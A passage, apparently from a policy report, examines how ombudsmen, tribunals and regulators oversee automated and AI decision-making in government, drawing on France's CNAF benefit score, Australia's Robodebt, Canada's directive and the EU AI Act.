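Learned models can also change between the decision and the appeal. CNAF's current score combines two models, one for months when claimants declared their own income and one for months when CNAF filled in the figures for them. The newer model's weight will increase each month until it determines the whole score from March 2027, according to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee. A household's score could therefore change during 2026 even if its circumstances stayed the same.

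To check an old score, a reviewer needs the exact version of the model and the data from the month the score was produced. An agency can also run a fixed set of test files after every update to see whose results have changed. The French court case has not produced such a test, and the claimants could not run one because they did not have the disputed model.

Leaving a model unchanged also carries risks. According to Clubic, CNAF's previous model was trained on data from 2015 to 2017 and stayed in use until January 2026. By then, its predictions of which households made mistakes relied on data that was about ten years old. Regular checks of randomly chosen households would show whether those predictions were still accurate.

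Andrews's stronger objection, that machine-learning systems give different outputs for the same inputs, is too broad. A model with fixed weights, such as CNAF's, gives the same score every time until someone changes the weights or the data. The objection applies to many uses of chatbots and other language models, which choose their words partly at random. If an official asked one to assess the same file twice, it might recommend approval once and refusal the next time.

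Reviewers can best test whether a model gives consistent recommendations by running the same file through it many times. If the recommendation differs in 5 per cent of runs, 59 runs have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one difference (1 − 0.95^59). The agency also has to keep the original output, because it may never be able to reproduce it. Robodebt, the Australian aged care tool and CNAF's score used fixed rules or weights, so they did not require this test and the bodies that examined them gained no practice in it.

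### Bias that no single file reveals

An unfair model can produce a plausible result in every file a reviewer reads. The unfairness appears only when someone compares groups. For 2024, CNAF's own statisticians compared the households in the top 5 per cent of scores with all claimants. They found that, in both the old model and the new one, several groups were over-represented at the top, including people on the minimum income benefit, the RSA.

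CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable enough to prove discrimination. La Quadrature du Net replied that the study covered every claimant, so sampling error could not explain the result. La Quadrature also calculated that score-based checks reached about 1.9 per cent of households in 2021, so nearly everyone inspectors checked would have come from the top 5 per cent of scores. The people checked may still have differed from that 5 per cent as a whole, but RSA recipients were also heavily over-represented in CNAF's figures for the checks themselves.

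The comparison still does not show whether the extra checks are justified. Only random checks could show that. CNAF argues that its method is bound to select more low-income households, and that random selection would just put pressure on different people. At a meeting in November 2025, CNAF (2025) heard that the Council of Europe had urged agencies since 2017 to give up such targeting and choose files at random, or at least to justify the targeting very rigorously.

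Oversight bodies have mostly judged evidence of bias that others produced. France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, supported the claimants' argument of indirect discrimination, but the figures came from CNAF and campaigners. In Sweden, journalists did the analysis, and the privacy commission closed its inspection without ruling on the model.

An ombudsman or privacy commission could run the comparison itself, because it can demand files that campaigners cannot see. It could measure how CNAF's new model treats people now by running the published code on current claimants' files, without needing the unpublished training data. It would also need to know which group each claimant belonged to, which can be difficult when an agency holds no data on, for example, ethnic origin. Privacy law discourages agencies from collecting such data, and the Dutch tax authority was fined partly for keeping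 people's second nationality. A privacy commission that wants agencies to test for bias may therefore have to let them collect sensitive details from a small sample of people, for that purpose alone.

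## Do these bodies have the money, staff and independence they need?

Testing whether a model treats groups of people fairly takes statisticians and time, and oversight bodies have been short of both since governments created them. The budget of France's privacy commission, the CNIL, rose from 3.1 million francs in 1979 to 7.4 million in 1980, and its second report forecast 8.4 million for 1981. Most of that growth came while the commission was hiring its first staff. The 14 per cent rise forecast for 1981 barely exceeded French inflation of about 13 per cent. The CNIL asked for four more posts for 1982 and did not expect to be fully set up before 1983, after large numbers of declarations had already arrived.

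Resources also affected who would take the job. Spiros Simitis, the law professor who followed Willi Birkelbach as data protection commissioner in Hesse, reportedly declined to become West Germany's first federal commissioner after the government cut the resources it had promised.

### Budgets and waiting times today

The Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 4* estimates the money and staff of each federal body for 2026–27. The table combines these estimates with case numbers from the Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload Report* (2026) and from data the Commonwealth Ombudsman released under freedom of information law. It also includes the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, with figures from that office's *Annual Report 2025*.

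| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | New cases | How far it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Review Tribunal, Australia | A$360.5 million | 1,227 | 7,430 in July 2026 | Median of 63 weeks to finish a case |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia | A$54.0 million | 330 | 26,038 in 2025 | Investigated 495 complaints |
| European Ombudsman | €15.6 million | 75 posts | 3,490 in 2025 | Opened 492 inquiries |

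Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, has 175 staff. Its budget falls 8 per cent this year, from A$39.8 million to A$36.6 million, just as it starts to enforce the new duty to disclose automated decisions. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, has 30,212 staff, or about 92 for every person in the Ombudsman's office. The Ombudsman also oversees the rest of the federal government and private health insurers.

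The Australian budget paper does not show how many of these people can read code or test a model. The European Ombudsman recruited one AI officer in 2025, whose job includes coordinating the office's own use of AI. One specialist can help investigators ask better questions and hire outside experts, but could hardly audit a system like the French family benefits score without help.

The tribunal's median time of 63 weeks mostly reflects migration and asylum cases, which make up 88 per cent of the 133,745 cases it has on hand. Social security appeals take a median of 10 weeks and disability insurance appeals 31. Moira Kemp, the invented claimant whose late wages a program counted in the wrong month, could expect a decision in about ten weeks, which is quick for a tribunal but a long time to go without rent money. Her wait could grow, because in July the tribunal received 629 social security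 cases and finished 459.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated 4,745 of the 27,038 complaints it received in 2020, or about 18 per cent. In 2025 it investigated fewer than 2 per cent. The *Ombudsman Statement* (2026) explains that staff assess every complaint and may pass it to the agency if that would solve the problem faster. They also consider how serious the problem is and whether the office has already looked at it. This is a sensible way to use 330 people, and a quick referral may suit most complainants better than a long investigation.

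But sending complaints back to agencies makes systemic errors harder to find. The Ombudsman uses trends in complaints to choose his larger investigations. If staff sent Moira's complaint back to the benefits agency, the office might record only that someone's payment had stopped. It would not learn that the program had misread the law unless somebody asked why the payment stopped.

The office has also been slow. Mitchell reports in *Ombudsman's service standards continue to nosedive* that after the Covid-19 pandemic it met its service standards for only 24 per cent of complaints, against a target of 90 per cent.

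### Abolished, replaced and restored

Ng points out that Australian governments have weakened oversight bodies through funding cuts, reduced powers and personal attacks. The Administrative Review Council lost its funding. It supervised the country's system of appeals and complaints, and had studied automation more closely than any other body.

The council's 2004 report, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, set out 27 principles for agencies, including that software should not exercise discretion and should keep a full record of how it reached each result. Officials later turned the principles into a practical guide, and the Ombudsman's current guide on automated decisions developed from it.

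The government stopped funding the council in 2015. It described this as part of a programme for smaller government and moved the council's functions into the Attorney-General's Department. Parliament did not repeal the provisions that created the council, so it still existed in law but had no members or staff. Robodebt began the same year. The president of the general appeals tribunal and the Ombudsman had both been members of the council, and without it they had no regular forum to compare what they knew about Robodebt.

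The Robodebt royal commission recommended bringing the council back, and the government did so when it replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal can report systemic issues to the council as well as to ministers. Its president, Emilios Kyrou (2025), wrote in *The Administrative Review Tribunal* that he had given notice of one such issue in 2024 and another in September 2025, both in social security. Two notices are few for a tribunal that received 85,051 applications in its first year, but a notice of this kind would have brought the rulings against Robodebt to ministers' attention.

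The government gave different reasons for replacing the old tribunal. Susan Templeman (2025), a government MP, told parliament that the previous government had used it to find jobs for political allies, 85 by her count, and that constituents had complained of cases taking years. Under the new law, members have to pass a merit-based assessment, and the president now decides which kinds of case they hear, instead of the Attorney-General.

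The backlog has since roughly doubled. Andrew Wallace, an MP critical of the reform, told parliament that the tribunal had more than 131,000 cases in May 2026, compared with about 65,000 five years earlier, and that the government had committed another $69 million to deal with them. The new design is probably not the main cause of the increase. Kyrou attributes it mostly to appeals over student visas, with asylum and disability cases also rising.

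In 2013 Britain abolished its Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, which had overseen tribunals and the wider system for settling disputes between citizens and the state. Ministers wanted to save money. They said the council was no longer necessary because a single courts and tribunals service now ran most tribunals independently of the departments whose decisions they reviewed, and the Ministry of Justice could look after policy itself. The point about independence from other departments was reasonable, but the service belonged to the Ministry of Justice, so abolishing the council left the ministry to judge a system it ran. Britain's present Administrative Justice Council has no basis in statute.

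### Complaints written with AI

Chatbots tell people which body to complain to and write their complaints for them. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* reports that the European Ombudsman's office has seen both. Complaints to the office rose by 54 per cent in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490, and the European Ombudsman believes this is partly because AI tools suggest the office. The office opened only 19 per cent more inquiries. In 2,008 cases it sent the person or the complaint to another body, mostly a national one, which suggests that chatbots often recommend the wrong office.

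Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy commission for the EU's own institutions, rose even more sharply, from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The Supervisor linked the increase to AI tools. Most of the complaints were inadmissible, and many concerned companies and national authorities.

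Australia's Fair Work Commission hears disputes between workers and employers rather than appeals against the government, but it has better evidence of how people write their applications. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said at least about 40 per cent of applicants admit to using AI, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026). Hatcher described a tool that asks for a few basic facts and then "invents the whole story". The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) forecasts that its workload will have grown by over 70 per cent in three years, while its estimated staff stays at 417.

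The 40 per cent figure is the share of applicants who use AI, and it doesn't show how many of them would have applied without it. The commission also lists other pressures, including more people representing themselves, though chatbots may give some of them the confidence to do so.

Elsewhere the link is weaker:

- In Alberta, Canada, written complaints to the ombudsman rose by 41 per cent in 2025–26, while all cases rose by 15 per cent, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *2025-2026 Alberta Ombudsman Annual Report Release*. The number of other cases therefore hardly changed. That is the pattern to expect if AI has made writing easier, although a better online form could produce it too.
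- The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales received 4,507 complaints in 2025–26, a rise of 27 per cent. Much of the increase concerned health services, so worse services could explain it as well as chatbots.
- Complaints to Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman rose by 19 per cent in 2025 but were still below the 2020 level.
- British social security appeals rose by 12 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. The tribunal also finished 26 per cent fewer cases, which did more to lengthen the queue than the extra appeals.

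Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have "drastically increased" the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaint bodies. The figures support this well for the two EU bodies and fairly well for the Fair Work Commission. They do not yet show how much of the increase at bodies that review benefit decisions comes from AI.

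More appeals can be a good result. Most people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it, often because they cannot find the right office or put their case into words, and a chatbot can help with both. At the earlier hypothetical agency, if AI persuaded another 200 wronged people to appeal, the tribunal would correct another 160 decisions. But staff lose time on complaints sent to the wrong body and on stories a chatbot has invented, because they have to read both before they can reject them.

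### How the bodies are responding

Some bodies have made rules about applicants' use of AI. From 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission must disclose it, check the content and make a declaration (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, *Mopping up AI Slop*, 2026). The Administrative Review Tribunal's president signed a similar direction in August, which covers when people must verify, explain or disclose their use of AI (Law Society of Tasmania, *Administrative Review Tribunal Practice Direction*, 2026). These rules should discourage invented facts. But someone who used a chatbot because she could not afford a lawyer may also be unable to check what it wrote about the law.

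Other changes save time. The Fair Work Commission is testing a process in which staff contact both sides within 14 days and try to settle the dispute informally. A law passed in February 2026 lets the Administrative Review Tribunal decide more cases on written material alone (Robbie, 2026, *New laws give ART greater flexibility to decide cases without hearings*). Moira would lose little without a hearing, because her payslips prove her case. But a man whose assessor overlooked his need for help at night might need a hearing to explain what the form left out.

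Oversight bodies have also begun to use AI. The European Ombudsman is testing a language model for summarising documents, researching law and improving drafts. Staff may not use it to decide whether a complaint is admissible, choose which complaints come first or settle the outcome. The system was developed by the European Commission, one of the institutions the Ombudsman investigates. The Ombudsman therefore relies on a supplier it may have to criticise, although an agreement bars Commission staff from seeing its files without authorisation.

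In Britain, immigration judges have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot, which outlines and summarises cases but cannot analyse evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The number of asylum appeals waiting there nearly doubled in a year. The Law Gazette reports that a working group of the Administrative Justice Council has recommended going further, saying that fixed rules or machine learning could sort cases, flag missing evidence and suggest the type of hearing. A tribunal that did this would need to keep the same records and run the same tests on its own software that it should expect from an agency. If a model wrongly steered certain claimants away from oral hearings, they would struggle to detect the pattern from their individual letters.

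The Administrative Review Tribunal is still writing its AI strategy, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026).

### Do elections, budgets and fixed terms protect a watchdog?

A common argument is that an oversight body can criticise the government if parliament chooses its head, its budget is separate from those of the departments it checks, and its head has a fixed term. The European Ombudsman meets all three conditions, since the European Parliament elects the Ombudsman for a fixed term and the office has its own section of the EU budget. The current Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took office in February 2025 and by November had found maladministration in how the Commission prepared several major legislative proposals. This is good evidence that an office with these protections can criticise a powerful institution, but it does not show that an office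 without them would have failed to do so.

A protected budget does not automatically grow when complaints rise by half. The Administrative Review Tribunal has a better arrangement because its funding rises with the number of applications, up to a cap, and its budget goes up by 36 per cent this year. However, applications have exceeded the capacity the government funds ever since the tribunal opened, and its estimated average staff has slipped from 1,230 to 1,227. Kyrou said in 2025 that delays in recruiting and appointing members had left the tribunal with far fewer than it needed. Because the government makes those appointments, it can slow a tribunal down, intentionally or not, without cutting its budget.

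Fixed terms matter less than they seem to. The 2017 Robodebt report, issued under an acting Ombudsman, did not discuss legality. His temporary position does not explain the omission, because his successor had a full appointment and left the subject out again in 2019. Lack of money does not explain the omissions either, since the office already held the relevant legal advice.

A government can also end a fixed term by abolishing the office. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, well before his six-year term was due to end. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that cutting his term short broke EU law, which requires privacy commissions to be independent. Members of Australia's old tribunal had to apply for places on the new one, and no international court could have reviewed that requirement.

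Australia's Administrative Review Council lost its funding and staff in 2015, the year Robodebt began, even though the Act of Parliament that established it remained in force. If the Act had also guaranteed the Council a minimum staff, the government would have had to ask Parliament to change the law and explain publicly why the administrative review system no longer needed oversight.

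## Should existing bodies or a new one oversee AI in government?

Ombudsmen and tribunals took on government software on top of their other work, and privacy commissions look mainly at data. In 2026, politicians in Britain and Australia were still arguing about whether these bodies can oversee AI adequately. Some want to give them more powers, while others want a specialist regulator. Canada relies on its departments to check themselves under common rules. The European Union has created AI regulators and is connecting them to the older bodies.

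### Strengthening the bodies that exist

People who favour the existing bodies argue that the law already covers AI. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the government cites data protection law, the Human Rights Act and public bodies' equality duties, and says an organisation has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or linear regression. On this view, officials and regulators mostly need more skill in applying existing laws.

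Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), broadly agreed. It told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the complex problems AI creates for privacy and data protection are not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to the legal commentary site Mondaq (2026). The ICO's evidence covered only its own field, so it does not settle whether other regulators could manage.

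In a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper also opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. The regulators who gave evidence to the human rights committee preferred a coordinating body to a single "super-regulator", according to Computer Weekly.

This approach has a practical advantage for Moira Kemp, the invented claimant whose benefit stopped because a program counted her late wages in the wrong month. Her case depends on benefits law, which a tribunal already knows and a technology regulator would have to learn.

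Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman has described the rules that would make independent scrutiny effective. Anderson (2025), in *Use of automated decision-making by government*, answered a consultation by the Attorney-General's Department, which was planning a legal framework for automated decisions. He wanted independent oversight written into the framework from the start, but did not say whether a new or an existing body should do it. His other proposals would help either one:

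- Agencies should not use software to make decisions that require discretion. Anderson considered an exception for agencies that could guarantee to follow administrative law, but doubted that such a guarantee would mean much or lead to prompt repayment if the system failed.
- The safeguards should cover administrative actions as well as final decisions, because an agency may wrongly conclude that an action does not affect anyone's rights.
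- Agencies should publish where they use automation and which law allows it, and should tell each person affected.
- They should prepare to correct mistakes on the scale at which software makes them, for example by cancelling debts in bulk.

He also pointed to a gap in freedom of information law. In a case in the state of Victoria, an applicant wanted to know how a behavioural interview program worked, but the review body found that the department did not "hold" the information because a private company had it.

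Clear rules of this kind would greatly help an office that can only make recommendations, because agencies find it hard to dismiss a finding that they broke the law. If a statute banned software from exercising discretion, the Ombudsman could find that a department had breached it.

The main weakness of the existing bodies is that most of them intervene late. Computer Weekly reports that neither the ICO nor Britain's communications and equality regulators can approve or refuse an AI product in advance. More powers would also not make a reluctant body use them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, for example, did not use its compulsory powers during Robodebt, Australia's unlawful debt scheme.

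Governments can give an existing office new duties, though, without waiting years to build a new one. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). How well the code works will still depend on the ICO having enough staff to find the agencies that ignore it. A new regulator might also give in to a department, as the Ombudsman did.

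### Creating a specialist regulator

The royal commission on Robodebt called for a body that would look for faults without waiting for complaints. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission as saying the body would have power to "monitor and audit automated decision-making processes", covering their technical side, fairness, bias and ease of use. The commission said this could be a new body or an expansion of an existing one.

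An audit of this kind could have exposed Robodebt early. An outside auditor would only have had to repeat the department's 2014 comparison of averaged debts with debts worked out by hand, and publish the results.

In September 2026, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* after an inquiry with ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee concluded that many regulators deal with some of the harm AI causes but none coordinates the work, so some people have nowhere to go for help. It also noted that people often do not know that AI has affected them.

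The committee called for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator. According to Mondaq, the regulator would be able to:

- approve systems that pose a high risk to human rights before anyone supplies or uses them,
- test systems, block their launch and order their withdrawal,
- issue mandatory codes of practice and penalise those who break them, and
- order remedies for individuals, who would not have to pay prohibitive costs.

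No oversight body in this history has held all of these powers. Sweden's Data Inspection Board could refuse permission for a file but could not award money, and Australia's tribunals can restore a benefit but cannot block a program.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to medicines. She said the drug industry does a great deal of good, but no developed country would go without a medicines regulator, even though general human rights law also applies. The comparison is a good argument for technical expertise and checks before launch. It works less well for benefit software, because what counts as a correct result depends on a statute. A regulator could confirm that Moira's program followed its specification in every test and still miss that the specification was based on a misreading of the law. To catch the error, the regulator would need benefits lawyers or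 a way to ask the tribunal.

The usual objection to a new regulator is that it would duplicate the work of existing bodies. Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises on ethics in government, rejected the idea in 2020 because a new regulator would "inevitably overlap" with bodies that already had to regulate AI in their own sectors, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*. Moira already has four places to take her case, and a fifth could add to the confusion.

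The standards committee accepted that existing regulators lacked expertise. It wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to fill the gap and to have its independence guaranteed by statute. The centre never got that guarantee and later became a unit of the technology ministry. The human rights committee can reasonably reply that Britain has already tried this milder alternative to a new regulator. The regulator it proposed would also be a central point of contact, so people would not have to work out which office covered their problem.

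The Joint Committee on Human Rights has no working example of the system it proposes. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country has an approach to AI regulation that is fit for purpose (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The closest precedents are the French and Swedish permit systems, whose regulators spent much of their time on harmless files. The committee would avoid some of this work by requiring approval only for high-risk uses, so the bill would depend heavily on how it defines "high risk".

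On 3 September 2026 the privacy campaign group Open Rights Group called for the UK to create an authority that could block the use of AI systems and require audits. The group wants the authority to be accountable to Parliament and independent of government and industry, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

### Making agencies check themselves

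Canada puts most of the work on the department that wants to use the software. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (Administrative Law Matters, 2023) counts 48 questions about risk and 33 about measures to reduce it. Topics include the system's design, its data and the kind of decision it makes.

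Each answer earns points, and the department's share of the possible risk points puts the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Share of risk points | Likely effect of the decisions | Can software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, short-term and usually reversible | Yes |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | No |
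| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | No |

The level determines how much the department must do. At the lower levels, the department can explain common results on a page of frequently asked questions. At the higher levels, it has to explain each refusal to the person affected, and a human must make the final decision. The requirements also cover peer review, staff training, contingency plans and approval to operate.

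If a department's answers on safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the directive takes 15 per cent off its risk score. A system with 55 per cent of the risk points starts at level III, but the deduction lowers it to about 47 per cent, which is level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision. The deduction rewards careful preparation, but it can remove the safeguard that claimants are most likely to notice.

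The best argument for self-checks is that they cover every new system before it starts, at a fraction of the cost of sending each one to a regulator. The department also knows the system better than any outsider. Administrative Law Matters adds that legislation changes slowly, while a policy can keep up with the technology.

But the same article lists serious gaps. The directive covers only new federal systems that serve people outside government. It does not require departments to explain favourable decisions, so bias in approvals can go unnoticed. It carries no sanctions, and the article calls it non-binding, although departments are supposed to follow it as internal policy. The article also suggests that Robodebt might not have counted as high-impact, because a department could have described its debts as reversible. Moira's lost benefit would raise the same problem, since the agency can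 always pay the arrears later, though by then she may have lost her home.

Anderson objected more generally that a compulsory risk assessment does not guarantee meaningful safeguards. He thought it was a useful supplement to legislation stating when agencies may automate a decision.

The record on compliance supports him. Australia has required agencies to follow a policy on responsible AI, last revised in December 2025, but research by an Australian university centre, cited in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), suggests that not all of them comply. The policy also leaves out software that does not use AI, so it would not have covered Robodebt. Australian agencies' poor record of disclosing automated decisions and the failures of America's internal data-matching boards also support his view.

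One answer is to require public bodies by law to check their own algorithms. In September 2024, Lord Clement-Jones, a British peer, introduced a bill to do this. Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* reports that ministers had "reservations" because they thought their own data reforms and the existing policy on publishing records of algorithms already dealt with his concerns. But that policy had produced few records by January 2025, which weakens the government's case.

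Australia has added one check to the process of writing laws. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), an automated system that makes decisions under legislation needs express authority from Parliament. Officials who want that authority must consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a draft bill. This requires someone outside the agency to consider whether software should make the decision, but it does not establish that the software will be right. The authority can also be broad, as the 2026 disability insurance law shows.

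### Linking AI regulators to rights bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI partly as Europe regulates toys and machinery. Each country names a market surveillance authority, which checks that products comply and can order their withdrawal. The high-risk systems listed in the Act include software that public authorities use to judge who is entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

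Market surveillance authorities know more about products than about discrimination or welfare law, so the Act connects them to bodies with that expertise. Four of its articles matter most for government decisions.

Article 27 requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The body must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system could affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain how people will supervise the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The body then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but does not have to wait for approval.

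Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and some ombudsmen, access to the documents that the Act requires. If the documents are not enough to show whether rights have been violated, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, so an ombudsman with no data scientists could still get a model tested.

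Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think the Act has been broken can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the person to a ruling on their case.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an official relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly harms them. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this right applies even when the software did not decide alone.

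This design is attractive because each body does the work it knows. Technical staff test the model, and rights bodies judge whether its effects are lawful. In the French dispute over the family benefits score, for example, a test under Article 77 could give the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, her own figures.

The rules will take a long time to have much effect. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but on 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU approved amendments that delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include benefit software. AI built into products has until 2 August 2028, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The delay covers Article 27. The other three provisions belong to a chapter that was due to apply in August 2026, but Article 77 mostly gives access to documents that nobody has to create until the end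 of 2027.

The Act's transitional rules give public authorities even longer, until August 2030, to make systems already in use comply. If the French score counts as high-risk AI, the model introduced in January 2026 might not have to comply until then, unless the fund significantly changes the model's design.

EU countries had to publish lists of their rights bodies by November 2024. Ireland named nine, including its Ombudsman, its data protection commission and its human rights and equality commission. Greece named four, including its ombudsman and privacy commission. Listed bodies get access to documents but no extra money to review them. Under the European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments, rights bodies would have requested documents through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from the agency or supplier. This would have spared agencies from answering several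 bodies at once, but an ombudsman's access would have depended on how quickly the authority acted.

More fundamentally, the Act leaves out purely rule-based programs such as Moira's and Robodebt's, whose faults could be found without machine learning expertise. A British AI Bill could have the same gap, depending on how Parliament defined AI.

### Australia's choices in 2026

Australia has debated these options for longer than most countries but has not yet chosen one. In 2023 the government accepted the royal commission's recommendation to consider a legal framework for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The public consultation that Anderson responded to ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).

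The Australian government released a list of AI safety priorities on 20 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* asks the Attorney-General to develop a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies, but does not name a body to enforce it. Industry minister Tim Ayres spoke of transparency and a code of practice for the whole public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. Such a code could be anything from a voluntary guide to a legal duty.

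The framework is separate from the national AI standards the prime minister announced that month. Information Age reports that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft the standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. The announcement focused on data centres, jobs and payment for artists whose work trains AI.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, offered an alternative on 7 September. Her Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill would cover ordinary rule-based programs as well as AI. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the main safeguards are:

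- a ban on unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, on automating discretionary judgements,
- a risk assessment before an agency automates a significant administrative action,
- notice and a meaningful explanation for the people affected,
- a human able to override the result when the use is high-risk, and
- a public register of systems.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman would review and audit agencies' use of automation and oversee the register, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*. Chaney's March policy paper calls independent oversight one of the most important requirements because it ensures that the rules apply in practice. Tribunal members did identify Robodebt as unlawful, and the Ombudsman held legal advice pointing the same way, so the paper is not quite right that the scheme continued because nobody independent had identified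 the problem. But neither had a duty to say so in public. An audit power would help most if the law also required the Ombudsman to publish a conclusion on whether each audited system was lawful.

The bill would also have to fit with the disability insurance law that Parliament passed weeks earlier. That law lets computer programs exercise discretion in some cases, which Chaney's bill would generally prevent. Anderson's submission supported the principle behind her bill. How much of the disability scheme the bill affected would depend on the bill's exceptions.

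In support, Chaney cites a survey of her constituents with 761 responses. More than 80 per cent were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to help make decisions, nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory rules in law, and nearly 65 per cent supported publishing how each system works. People who answer a survey on this subject probably care about it more than most, so these figures do not show what Australians in general think.

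The government is unlikely to support the bill, according to the Kyabram Free Press. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said the department was still consulting widely to make its framework "appropriate, effective, and durable". Taking time over a law that would apply to every federal agency has some merit, but agencies have kept automating in the meantime. In aged care, they have done so without letting assessors override the software's funding decisions.

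Chaney, quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), said the government's later fix applied only to aged care cases that were "clearly incorrect". She wants one standard for every agency so people do not have to campaign against each system separately. The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, called in November for an independent body to inspect and investigate automated systems. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on the centre's work, reports that the government had not set a date for its draft framework and that Chaney's bill was still before the House.

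### Where the approaches part

The four approaches give different people the power to check and stop a system.

| | Existing bodies | Britain's proposed regulator | Canada's directive | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before launch? | Usually the agency alone | The regulator, for high-risk uses | The agency, with peer review for some systems | The agency, which reports to the regulator |
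| Who can give binding orders? | Tribunals and courts on decisions, and privacy commissions on data | The regulator | Nobody outside government | The market surveillance authority |
| Who can stop a system? | Courts and, in Europe, privacy commissions | The regulator | The government itself | The market surveillance authority |

The disagreement about when to review a system is about which faults a reviewer can find before launch. At that stage, a reviewer can check whether the law authorises the system and whether its method makes sense. France's privacy commission refused GAMIN, a tool for picking out children at risk, on the second ground in 1981. A reviewer can also run old cases with known answers through the software, but this will miss a problem like Moira's unless one of those cases includes someone paid late. Checking a random sample of real decisions would eventually find her case,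 but only after she had lost her benefit. An overseer would do both kinds of review if it had enough staff. Otherwise it would have to choose, probably by how hard the harm is to reverse.

The main argument for advisory rather than binding powers is speed. Austria's privacy commission banned a jobseeker scoring tool in 2020, and three years later the courts were still considering whether it had the power to do so. An ombudsman's recommendation isn't binding, so an agency has no order to appeal. But binding powers matter most when a remedy would cost money or take control away from a minister, because agencies are then most likely to refuse advice.

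One expert body can test AI systems while existing bodies decide whether the results are lawful. Testing a model takes the same skills whether it scores jobseekers or children, so it makes sense for one group of specialists to do it, but deciding lawfulness takes knowledge of the particular field. Article 77 divides the work this way, and the audit body that the Robodebt commission recommended could have done the same by testing systems for the Ombudsman and the tribunal. The arrangement fails if the specialists can refuse requests or take years to answer, so the bodies that decide lawfulness need a deadline they can enforce.

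The power to stop a system is the hardest to use. If a regulator switched off the software that pays Australia's disability insurance claims because one in a hundred payments was wrong, the other 99 would also go unpaid until staff could take over. A regulator will hesitate, or give the agency time to change, as the French commission did when it let GAMIN run for more than a year after refusing to approve it. An agency can make its system almost impossible to stop by cutting the staff who used to do the work by hand.

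Canada's directive partly addresses this problem by requiring contingency plans for some systems. A regulator could insist on seeing the plan before launch, and could also order an agency to suspend only part of a system. In Moira's case, the agency would keep paying everyone and suspend only the rule that cancels benefits after a late wage payment.
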